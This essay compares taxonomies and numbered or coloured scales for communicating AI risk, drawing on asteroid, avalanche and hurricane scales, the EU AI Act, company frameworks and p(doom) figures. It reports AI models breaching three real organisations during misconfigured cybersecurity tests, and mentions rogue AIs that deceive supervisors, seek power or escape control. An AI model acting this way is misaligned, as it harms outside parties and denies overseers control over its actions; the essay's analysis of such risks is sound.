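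The AI researcher Krueger (2023) objects for another reason in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. He argues that calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses the people who built the system and should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain who achieved exactly what he intended. He later clarified that he objects mainly to presenting accident and misuse as the only possibilities.

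Several people disputed Krueger's reading of "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong, and Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes gave the example of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A presidential commission investigated it as an "accident" and still assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Rob Bensinger worried that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

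This dispute is largely about what listeners infer from a word, but no one involved had asked any listeners. The Uber crash offers a partial test. "Accident" correctly conveys that nobody at Uber wanted the car to kill anyone, while "misuse" would suggest that someone did. But "accident" doesn't convey that engineers had deliberately switched off the brake, which most people would want to know before assigning blame. The word leaves the question of responsibility open, and Krueger is right that a careless listener may conclude that no one was responsible because no one intended the harm.

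His opponents have a strong point too. Byrnes wrote that newcomers keep assuming he means deliberate destruction even after he has told them 25 times that he doesn't. Readers will often make the same mistake if an explanation has no word for "nobody wanted this". Krueger himself suggested "unintentional" as a better term and advised people to spell out what they mean. A sentence such as "nobody would want this to happen, but the companies would have known that they were taking the risk" does that, but it takes about twenty words.

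### Four categories, or three

The scheme from the Center for AI Safety keeps deliberate harm as one category and divides the rest by cause:

- Malicious use is deliberate harm by people, including bioterrorism, the release of uncontrolled AI agents, and propaganda, censorship and surveillance.
- The AI race is competition that pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them, for example in automated warfare or by automating most work.
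- Organisational risks are accidents at the organisations that build or use AI, such as a leaked or stolen model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters.
- Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control because they optimise flawed goals, drift towards new ones, seek power or deceive their supervisors.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the four causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal. In their scheme, "accidental" refers to organisational failures and excludes rogue AI, whereas *Proposal* uses "accident" for almost exactly what they call rogue AI.

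Giving the race its own heading draws attention to the kind of pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found missing from the two-part scheme. But the four categories are different sorts of thing. A race kills people only indirectly, by making the other three dangers more likely, for instance when it gives companies a reason to skip tests. The categories also overlap. Criminals who steal a model exploit an organisational failure to commit malicious use, and a person who deliberately releases a power-seeking agent creates a rogue AI through malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss such connections near the end of their paper, but a reader who remembers only the four headings may picture four separate routes to disaster, each with its own probability.

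The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written for governments, sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from the wide use of AI across society and include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

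Calling loss of control a "malfunction" groups it with familiar faults such as a chatbot's invented facts. This makes it sound less exotic, which may help with an audience that expects science fiction. But people usually understand a malfunction as a defect in a product that otherwise works, and they expect the maker to repair it. The feared system would instead be highly competent at pursuing the wrong goal. A reader who sees only the heading could easily conclude that engineers will soon fix the problem.

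### Two taxonomies that would not merge

Slattery and the MIT team tried to combine existing classifications of AI risk into a single scheme, but they needed two. Some of the classifications they gathered sorted risks by broad causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others listed more specific hazards, such as "Noisy Training Data". Neither kind could be nested within the other, because one cause can lead to many hazards and one hazard can have many causes. The team therefore classified each risk twice, once by cause and once by hazard.

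Their causal taxonomy sorts each risk in three ways: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment, the point at which a developer puts the system to use. Each has a further option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy has seven members:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
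- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Loss of control falls mostly into the last of these, in the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Another subdomain there covers the welfare of AI systems.

Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as its source presented it, so their percentages describe what people have written, not how often things go wrong. The sources presented 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. They left the remaining 31% unclear, so sorting those into misuse or accident would require guessing.

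The percentages also show how much a short scheme can alter proportions. Competition between developers or states accounts for 1% of the risks in the database, and AI systems that pursue their own goals account for 7%. Each corresponds roughly to one of the four headings in the Center for AI Safety's scheme. That emphasis may be justified, since the Center is concerned with catastrophes and most of the database is not, but a newcomer who sees four headings is likely to assume that the four dangers are similarly important. The database's 24 subdomains are too many for a newcomer to remember and are more useful as a checklist for writers.

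### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts existential risks by how quickly and by what path they lead to catastrophe. A decisive existential risk is the possibility of an abrupt, very large event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a superintelligent system that takes over. An accumulative existential risk builds up from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a frog in slowly heating water and to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

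On the accumulative path, a local disturbance spreads through connected systems, as when one failed power station overloads its neighbours, and feedback amplifies it. Eventually the whole system crosses a threshold, after which a modest shock can do enormous damage. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has made citizens afraid to speak freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A stable society might cope with any one of these problems, but in the story each makes the others harder to manage.

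This scheme connects concerns that people often treat as competing. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about existential risk, said that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias and other present harms. On the accumulative view, some present harms could be early steps towards a catastrophe, and a listener can accept this without believing in superintelligence.

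The view is less helpful for judging when to worry, because Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say where the thresholds lie. Readers can't use it to tell whether society is near one, and almost any bad news about AI can seem to support it. Not everyone would accept the category either, since the philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, reserves "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event. Listeners may also take "gradual" to mean "mild", although both of her paths lead to the same outcome.

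The cause of a catastrophe doesn't determine how quickly it unfolds or when it happens. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI brings separate catastrophic risks, including accumulative risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The paper also notes that governments might prevent catastrophic misuse for years and then suffer it anyway, once the technology, the institutions or the people in charge had changed. A timeline that placed misuse early and loss of control late would hide the possibility of late misuse.

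### One incident in five schemes

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its AI models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The harm was far short of a catastrophe, but the case doesn't fit neatly into any risk category.

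| Scheme | Where the breaches fit | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse against accident | Accident | The people who set up the tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organisational risks, possibly rogue AIs too | The company's procedures, or the way it trained the models |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Malfunctions by cause, malicious use by type of harm | The developer, or an attacker who did not exist |
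| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human and unintentional, or AI and intentional | The testers, or the models |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | The developer |
| Kasirzadeh | Accumulative, as one small disruption among many | Nobody in particular |

"Accident" is the natural choice in the two-part scheme, since there is no sign that Anthropic wanted real organisations attacked. It fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition less clearly, because they define an accident by the AI system's unintended behaviour, and a model that breaks into the wrong target during a hacking test may be doing what its testers asked. The error would then lie in the test. It would also lie in the models if they had signs that the targets were real and carried on regardless. In that case, "rogue AI" would be a reasonable second heading, and the fault would extend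 beyond one badly arranged test to the way the company trains its systems. A structural explanation would need evidence that commercial pressure had led someone to cut corners, as at Uber, and the bare facts of the disclosure neither show this nor rule it out.

The International AI Safety Report treats cyberattacks as a form of malicious use. The Anthropic case matches that category in its harm but not its cause, because the breaches came from a test rather than a malicious attacker. The MIT domains have the same problem. They put cyberattacks under "malicious actors and misuse", so the breaches fit best in a subdomain for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which Slattery and colleagues define broadly enough to include harm without a malicious person.

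Their causal taxonomy gives the oddest result, because it can classify the same event as both unintentional and intentional. Under it, an intentional outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Anthropic's staff did not expect to breach anyone's systems, so the event was unintentional as a human action. But if a model broke into a system because that was its task, the breach was an expected result of the model's goal, so the event also counts as AI-caused and intentional. Reporting only the second description would make the model sound malicious. The timing category could also mislead the public. One of the models was for internal use only, so its breach would count as "pre-deployment", which people might take to mean that nothing had yet left the laboratory.

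In Kasirzadeh's scheme, a single breach matters only for what it adds to a longer series, for instance by making companies trust their own security less. People who believe in decisive risk would instead treat the breach as evidence of what more capable systems might do. None of these placements is wrong, but a writer who picks one without comment takes a position on who should be held responsible for the breaches, and most readers will not notice.

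### How the public divides the dangers

Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 asked which concerned them more, 52% chose AI used by humans to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents that harm humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity. The question followed the usual division between misuse and AI that acts by itself, with no option for harm that results from competition or carelessness. Neither option would have fit someone who feared a disaster like the Uber crash on a far larger scale.

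A forced choice can also make people seem less worried about the second danger than they are. The CBS News poll that month asked its 2,051 respondents about the two dangers separately. It found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. So a good part of the public holds both fears, and the Quinnipiac figures show which is greater.

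A study with more categories found a similar order. Travis M., in *Study Report*, published by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, describes a survey of 403 US participants in October 2025. They came from an online recruitment platform, so they may not be typical of the country. Each participant saw 16 possible concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). From most to least worrying, the average ratings put them in this order:

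1. misinformation, including deepfakes
2. scams and manipulation of individuals
3. authoritarian control
4. job losses
5. concentration of power
6. autonomous weapons ("slaughterbots")
7. ceding more and more control to AI
8. ideological bias
9. plagiarism of human work
10. bias and discrimination
11. inequality
12. people using AI secretly
13. superintelligence
14. low-quality AI content
15. relationships with AI
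16. suffering by AI systems themselves

The top three concerns all involve people using AI against others, and they ranked clearly above the bottom twelve. Many of the middle rankings could change with a different sample. Of the sixteen concerns, all but AI suffering averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so ranking thirteenth doesn't mean that participants dismissed superintelligence.

Superintelligence's low ranking may partly reflect how the researchers divided the list. Loss of control has no entry of its own, but parts of it appear under superintelligence (thirteenth), ceding control (seventh) and perhaps autonomous weapons (sixth). If the researchers had merged all the forms of deception into one item and divided superintelligence into three, the ranking would have looked rather different even if people's fears were the same. The ratings also combine likelihood and severity, so a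 participant who thought superintelligence would be disastrous but very unlikely might give it a low score.

Participants may not distinguish the categories as clearly as specialists do. Those who were more worried about one of the 16 concerns, such as deepfakes, tended to be more worried about the others too. The average correlation between ratings was 0.48, and a single underlying factor explained about half of the variation.

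In an experiment in the same study, half of the participants (200 people) saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also saw a longer description and examples. The longer text raised average worry by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment varied the amount of detail and measured worry, so it did not test whether grouping the concerns helps people understand them.

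No published experiment appears to have tested that, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show three groups the same dozen short descriptions of AI dangers, unsorted for the first group, under "misuse" and "accident" for the second, and under the Center for AI Safety's four headings for the third. A day later, participants would list the dangers they remembered and say whether a few statements were true, such as "an AI catastrophe could only happen if somebody wanted it to". They would also read about a new case, perhaps the Uber crash, and say who was responsible. If the "accident" group blamed Uber less than the others did, that would support Krueger's objection.

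## Scales with numbered or coloured levels

Categories show how dangers differ in kind. Someone who hears about biased hiring software and engineered viruses in the same talk will also want to know which is worse. An ordered scale places dangers on levels, such as numbers from 0 to 10 or colours from green to red. Its designers have to decide what to measure, where to divide the levels, and what people should do at each one. For AI, they could measure the probability of a harm, its severity, how soon it might come, or what a system is capable of, and the rankings can be quite different depending on which they choose.

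### The Torino scale for asteroids

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public about objects that might hit Earth, and two proposals for rating AI catastrophe copy it. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, devised the scale in the 1990s, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. According to NASA, it combines the likelihood of a collision with the damage that the collision would do. The result is a whole number with a colour:

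- White (0): the object will almost certainly miss, or it is too small to do much harm.
- Green (1): a routine discovery and no cause for public concern.
- Yellow (2–4): astronomers should pay attention. Levels 3 and 4 start at a 1% chance of collision. An object at level 3 could cause local destruction, and one at level 4 could devastate a region.
- Orange (5–7): a serious but uncertain threat, for which governments may need contingency plans.
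- Red (8–10): a certain collision, with local, regional or global damage.

The time left before a possible collision affects the advice but not the level. At levels 3 and 4, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away.

Universe Today reported that until 2005 the scale described objects at levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, complained in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that the public saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next. The revised scale describes such objects as "meriting attention by astronomers" and adds that new observations will most likely bring them down to level 0.

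### Asteroid 2024 YR4

When a risk is close to the cut-off between two levels, a trivial difference between estimates can look like a disagreement about whether there is any danger. This happened with an asteroid that a telescope in Chile detected on 27 December 2024, as recounted in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025). Three monitoring systems, one American and two European, calculated a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit Earth in December 2032. Their figures differed by less than 20%, but that was enough to put the asteroid on level 1 in the European systems and level 0 in the American one.

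By late January the chance had passed 1%, and the asteroid, about 60 metres across, reached level 3. Passing 1% also required NASA to notify other US agencies and the International Asteroid Warning Network to notify other countries. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search of older telescope data for the asteroid, reports that only two earlier objects had ever gone above level 1. Apophis spent a week at level 4 in 2004, and the other object spent three months at level 2 in 2006.

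NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28% and finally to 0.004%. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives a slightly lower peak of 2.8%, from the agency's own calculations.

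A rise followed by a sudden fall is normal. Astronomers knew the asteroid's future position only as a long strip of possible locations, with Earth inside it. Suppose the strip is 1 million kilometres long and every point on it is equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations halve the strip and Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles to about 2.5%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. One more night's observations may then leave Earth outside the strip, and the chance drops to almost zero.

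The level changed much less than the odds of impact. Binzel noted in Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* (2025) that the asteroid stayed at level 3 while the odds rose above 3% and fell back to 1.5%. It dropped to level 1 once the odds were below 1%. The only higher level it could have reached was 8, which is for collisions that are certain, because it was too small to do the regional damage that level 4 requires.

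No survey of the public's reaction to the fall in the odds seems to have been published, so the evidence is mostly news coverage. Michigan Public's *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025) opened with a reminder that astronomers had called this the most likely outcome. Live Science quoted Binzel as saying that the description of level 3 had predicted it. Yeomans thought the public saw earlier episodes as false alarms, but neither outlet treated this one that way. The revised wording may have helped, since reporters could quote an official description that said a fall was likely, but two reports are weak evidence of how the public reacted.

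Much of this success depends on astronomy. Three groups calculated nearly the same probability from the same observations, and a few clear nights were enough to settle the matter. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe in this way. New evidence about AI may narrow the disagreement between experts, but they can't expect an answer by any particular date.

### One colour scale for all catastrophes

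*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017; published in *Futures* in 2018) adapts the Torino scale to every kind of danger that could end humanity. It gives one of six colours to each whole type of event, such as all asteroid impacts together. Each colour stands for a range of probabilities that this type of event causes human extinction within 100 years, and for an amount of prevention, taken from other researchers' classification of possible responses.

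| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Matching response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and programmes | An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | A supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | A full-scale nuclear war that causes extinction |
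| Red | 10–100% | Rationing, population control, sweeping regulation | Failure to control AI |
| Purple | Imminent | An economy organised around survival | A world war about to begin |

Most of the ranges span a factor of 100 because Turchin and Denkenberger think experts can estimate such probabilities only very roughly. They argue that the imprecision does little harm, since the right response rarely depends on the exact figure. They write that an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact would call for nearly the same action as one with a 25% chance. But if the asteroid were large enough to kill everyone, 5% would be orange and 25% red on their own scale, and the response would change from a large research project to rationing.

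The fixed period of 100 years makes it possible to compare risks that people state in different ways. Suppose that a danger has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in any one year, and that this never changes. Humanity survives each year with probability 0.999, so the chance of extinction at some point in the century is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. That is orange, just short of red. At 0.11% a year the total would be 10.4% and the colour red, though no one could measure such a small difference for a new technology.

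Turchin and Denkenberger think the probability of a catastrophe from AI is unknown, and that a constant yearly chance would be the wrong model for a technology that changes so fast. They therefore have a substitute rule, which they explained more plainly in an online forum post. If experts can't put a probability on a risk, they choose its colour by the level of prevention it requires. Without a yearly figure, the experts in the example above would still choose orange if they thought the danger called for a giant research project, but they would choose red if they thought only sweeping regulation would do. Turchin and Denkenberger chose red for AI.

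The rule lets them rate AI without inventing a probability, but it is close to circular. Policymakers would use the scale to learn how much prevention a danger deserves, but the rule requires someone to have decided that already. A legislator who doubts that AI needs strict regulation has no separate estimate to examine. Readers also can't tell from the colour whether red means "at least 10%" or "unknown, but act as if it were high". Another table in the paper lists AI with the wrong goals among risks with a probability of 1–10%, which alone would make it orange. It is in the column for events that destroy all life on Earth, and this greater severity presumably explains the red.

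Gradual harm fits the scale poorly. When a reader of the forum post asked what kind of global warming it covered, someone replied that a global catastrophe should probably be more like a one-time event, because otherwise cancer would count too. That definition would largely exclude Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which small disruptions weaken society until it collapses.

### Dorigo's scale for AI

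The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a Torino scale for AI alone on the website Science 2.0, soon after signing an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. He sorts each threat into one of five bands of likelihood, from "very low" (0.01% or less) to "very high" (50% or more), and one of three levels of severity. Low severity means the effects stay within one place or field, medium means major disruption of society, and high means a threat to humanity's existence. He combines likelihood and severity into an index, on which threats of low severity score 0 to 4 and those of medium severity 4 to 8. A threat of high severity scores 9 if its likelihood is very low and 10 otherwise.

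Under these rules, a superintelligence with the wrong goals scores 10 whether its chance of ending humanity is 0.02% or 60%. Dorigo intends this, since he thinks an existential threat must rank very high however unlikely it is. But people who know the Torino scale for asteroids would misunderstand the result, because a 10 on that scale means a certain collision, while a 10 on Dorigo's requires a chance of only a little over 1 in 10,000.

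Dorigo stresses that his ratings are arbitrary and shouldn't guide spending. He hopes that arguments over the exact numbers will move the discussion forward, which is reasonable among people who can see his whole table. A newspaper reader who sees "AI: 10 out of 10" would not see that discussion.

### Levels in law, companies and incident records

The scales already in official or commercial use do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) describes the four levels in a 2023 draft, and the final law kept the same structure, which officials usually draw as a pyramid. The top level covers "unacceptable" uses, such as some forms of social scoring, which the law bans. "High-risk" uses include hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure,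 and companies must document and check these systems before selling them. "Limited risk" covers chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Spam filters and video games are "minimal risk" and are subject only to voluntary codes.

Novelli and colleagues object that a system's area of use largely determines its risk level in advance. They would prefer to assess realistic scenarios, including who is exposed to the system, how vulnerable those people are and what safeguards exist.

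A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no place on the pyramid because it has no single use. One company could build a spam filter on it and another a recruitment tool. The law therefore covers these models separately, with stricter duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. It presumes a model has such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold as in the bills by Sanders and Casar. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Someone who knows only the pyramid, which puts exam-marking software in the high-risk level, might wrongly conclude that the EU has no rules for a model that could help to make a biological weapon.

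The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of capability, which the company applies separately to fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to such harm. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

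On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. It began releasing the model two days later. The level describes what Astra can do without restrictions, whereas the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

News outlets reported the "Critical" level in different ways. Reuters headlined its August report *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, which turned a capability level into a risk level. Help Net Security kept closer to OpenAI's meaning with "potential critical cyber capabilities", but without the capital letter most readers would read "critical" as simply "very serious". Axios left the term out of its September headline and reported that OpenAI would limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber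 tools. Readers can understand that without knowing the framework, but they won't learn from it that Astra had reached the top level.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used numbered AI Safety Levels, from ASL-1 upwards, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its documents now refer to thresholds for particular abilities, such as CB-2, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, but a reader who hears only "below CB-2" would miss the warning. Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause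 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. People can conclude less from a level when the company may change its response to it.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm that has already happened on five levels, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", for each of 13 kinds of harm. A language model assigns the levels from reports in a public database of AI incidents, and MIT says the model's ratings agree with the experts' consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other. The tracker rates single incidents, so it misses harm that builds up across many, such as job losses. It would also give a near miss a low rating. If an AI system escaped its developers' control for a day and did no damage, the incident could be rated Negligible for every kind of harm, even if safety researchers considered it the most important event of the year.

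One model can have several of these levels at once. If a firm used Astra to screen job applicants, the screening tool would be high-risk under the AI Act and the underlying model would be Critical in cybersecurity. If the tool wrongly rejected one applicant, that incident would probably be near the bottom of MIT's scale. The EU's "high" can refer to unfair treatment at work, while OpenAI's "High" refers to a possible contribution to thousands of deaths, so a writer who uses the word has to say which scale it comes from.

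### How people read levels

No published study seems to have tested whether the public understands the AI scales. The closest evidence comes from mountaineers and skiers. European avalanche services use five levels, and scientists think the danger rises exponentially, multiplying with each level. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) report a study in which 320 users of Scottish avalanche forecasts estimated, for each level, the chance that someone crossing a large, steep slope would trigger an avalanche. The users gave either a percentage or a number of avalanches per 100 slopes or days. Nineteen of Scotland's 24 professional forecasters also gave estimates, as a number per 100 slopes.

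| Danger level | Users' average answer (out of 100) | Forecasters' average answer (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Moderate | 23.9 | 17.3 |
| Considerable | 46.1 | 41.5 |
| High | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Very high | 83.9 | 81.8 |

Both groups read the scale as if risk rose by roughly the same amount at each level. The users' average nearly triples from low to moderate but rises by only about a quarter from high to very high. Studies of real avalanche risk have found no such flattening. One estimated that the chance of triggering an avalanche rises about tenfold with each level, and another, based on Swiss accident and GPS data, found that personal risk rises about fourfold at each of the first two steps. Ebert and colleagues also applied a loose test of exponential thinking, which required only that each increase be larger than the last. About 11% of users and 20% of forecasters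 passed.

Participants also put the chances far too high. Ebert and colleagues cite 1% as a reasonable upper limit for a fresh slope at "considerable", but users answered 46% on average. The method may explain part of both errors. The slider accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so nobody could answer 0.1%, and anyone who started above 6 could not double the figure at every step. The question also left out the size of avalanches and how widespread the unstable snow is, which help determine the official level. But a North American study that asked about the danger as a whole had a similar result, and about 65% of people thought the danger rose in even steps.

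The same mistake would be worse with Turchin and Denkenberger's colours. Orange stands for a probability 100 times higher than yellow, but someone who sees six evenly spaced colours would think it only somewhat higher. Printing the probability range beside the colour might help, though perhaps not much, given the Scottish forecasters' answers.

People can also misread a scale for one hazard as a measure of all hazards. The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed alone. Turchin and Denkenberger cite it as an example of useful simplicity, because it translates obscure wind readings into expected damage to houses. But Edward Rappaport of the US National Hurricane Center found in 2014 that water caused about 90% of direct US deaths from Atlantic storms over the previous half-century. Hurricane Katrina had weakened from Category 5 to Category 3 by the time it reached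 Louisiana in 2005, and it killed more than a thousand people, many of them in floods. A resident who followed only the category might have felt safer as the storm approached. Similarly, an AI model below "High" in every field that OpenAI tracks could still be dangerous in a field it doesn't track.

The Torino scale combines the probability of an asteroid impact and the damage it would do into a single number. Apophis, which is 335 metres wide, reached level 4 in 2004 with a peak probability of 2.7%. The asteroid 2024 YR4 had a higher probability but reached only level 3, because it would have done less damage. Someone who sees only the levels can't tell that 2024 YR4 was more likely to hit. Astronomers avoid most of this confusion by also publishing the probability and the object's size. The confusion would matter more with AI, because people disagree so much about the probability. Someone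 who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and someone who puts it at one in a million would be only one point apart on Dorigo's scale, at 10 and 9.

The US government's colour code for terrorism failed for other reasons. The government introduced it in 2002, with five colours from green to red, and abandoned it in 2011. In those nine years the national level never went below yellow, the middle colour. The government used red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. Air travel then stayed at orange until the system ended. Passengers who heard the same colour at the airport for years could learn nothing new from it, and officials usually didn't name a specific threat or recommend any action. Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, acknowledged that the colours often gave people little practical information. Alerts under the replacement system describe the threat,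 recommend precautions where possible and expire on a set date.

AI's rating could get stuck on red in the same way. Turchin and Denkenberger gave AI that colour years before ChatGPT was released. Since red covers probabilities from 10% to 100%, the colour would stay the same if the probability fell from 80% to 15%. The asteroid 2024 YR4 also stayed on one level, but this did no harm because the official description explained what would probably happen next, and that happened within a month.

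Advice is also harder to attach to AI levels. A skier can stay off a slope and a coastal family can evacuate, but nobody can prepare at home for human extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger accept this and say that the public can choose which politicians to vote for and which prevention projects to fund. OpenAI's levels are instructions to OpenAI, so outsiders who hear that a model is "Critical" get a warning with no advice. For a model that is good at hacking, the company could at least tell people to install security updates promptly.

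### Levels based on expected harm

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard for AI risk levels, or "tiers". In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue for basing the tiers on numbers where possible. A company would estimate the chance that a system causes a given amount of harm, measured in units such as deaths or dollars, and the tier would depend on both the chance and the amount. In their invented example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not, while the limit for fairly insignificant harm is between 85% and 95%. Each tier would have safeguards chosen in advance, and a company that couldn't bring a system down to an acceptable tier would not release it.

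A tier for expected harm would be more informative than a capability level. Two models may be equally good at hacking, but the one whose safeguards criminals can easily bypass is more dangerous. The tier would separate them, and it would fall if the company improved its safeguards. Numbers would also let governments add up the risk from different companies, which they cannot do with ratings such as "High". Caputo and colleagues consider the combined risk important because society bears all of it. If ten companies each had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1% a year.

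Caputo and colleagues think that cybersecurity suits this approach best. Companies and governments already record attacks, so there is a baseline for comparison, and small harms will probably come before large ones. Loss of control has neither advantage, and its possible outcomes vary so widely that even the severity is hard to estimate. Where the margins of error are too large, they recommend tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would be a full disaster of a particular kind, and lower tiers partial versions of it. They would use capability levels only as a last resort. They also want safety buffers that put a system close to a cut-off into the higher tier.

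This leaves the public without numbers for the danger that is hardest to explain. Numbers would not remove every difficulty, because a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.001% chance of a million deaths both amount to ten expected deaths, but many people would want to treat them differently. To do so, they would need to see the probability and the severity as well as the tier.

Companies currently set most of the cut-offs themselves. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk is acceptable, and they suggest surveying the people affected as one way to start. The survey answers would be useful only if respondents read the tiers correctly, and most of the professionals who issue avalanche forecasts misread the tiers on the avalanche scale.

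## Saying how likely a catastrophe is

A level on a scale often combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. To convey only the likelihood, a speaker can give a percentage ("a 5% chance"), a frequency ("1 in 20") or a word ("unlikely"). Listeners react differently to these forms, even when all three express the same belief. They also need to know what might happen, by when and under what conditions.

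### P(doom)

People who work on AI often sum up their view of the risk in a number called p(doom), after the notation p(x) for the probability of x. "Doom" is half-joking slang for extinction or something comparably bad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures that well-known people have given. Of these, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, gave the lowest, less than 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the highest, 99.9%. Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10–25%.

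These people were not all estimating the same thing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is listed at 46%. In a 2023 post on his views about "doom", he gave that figure for the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its prospects within ten years of building powerful AI, an outcome that need not kill anyone. He put an AI takeover at 22%, and the death of most humans within those ten years at 20%. A reporter could quote any of the three as Christiano's p(doom).

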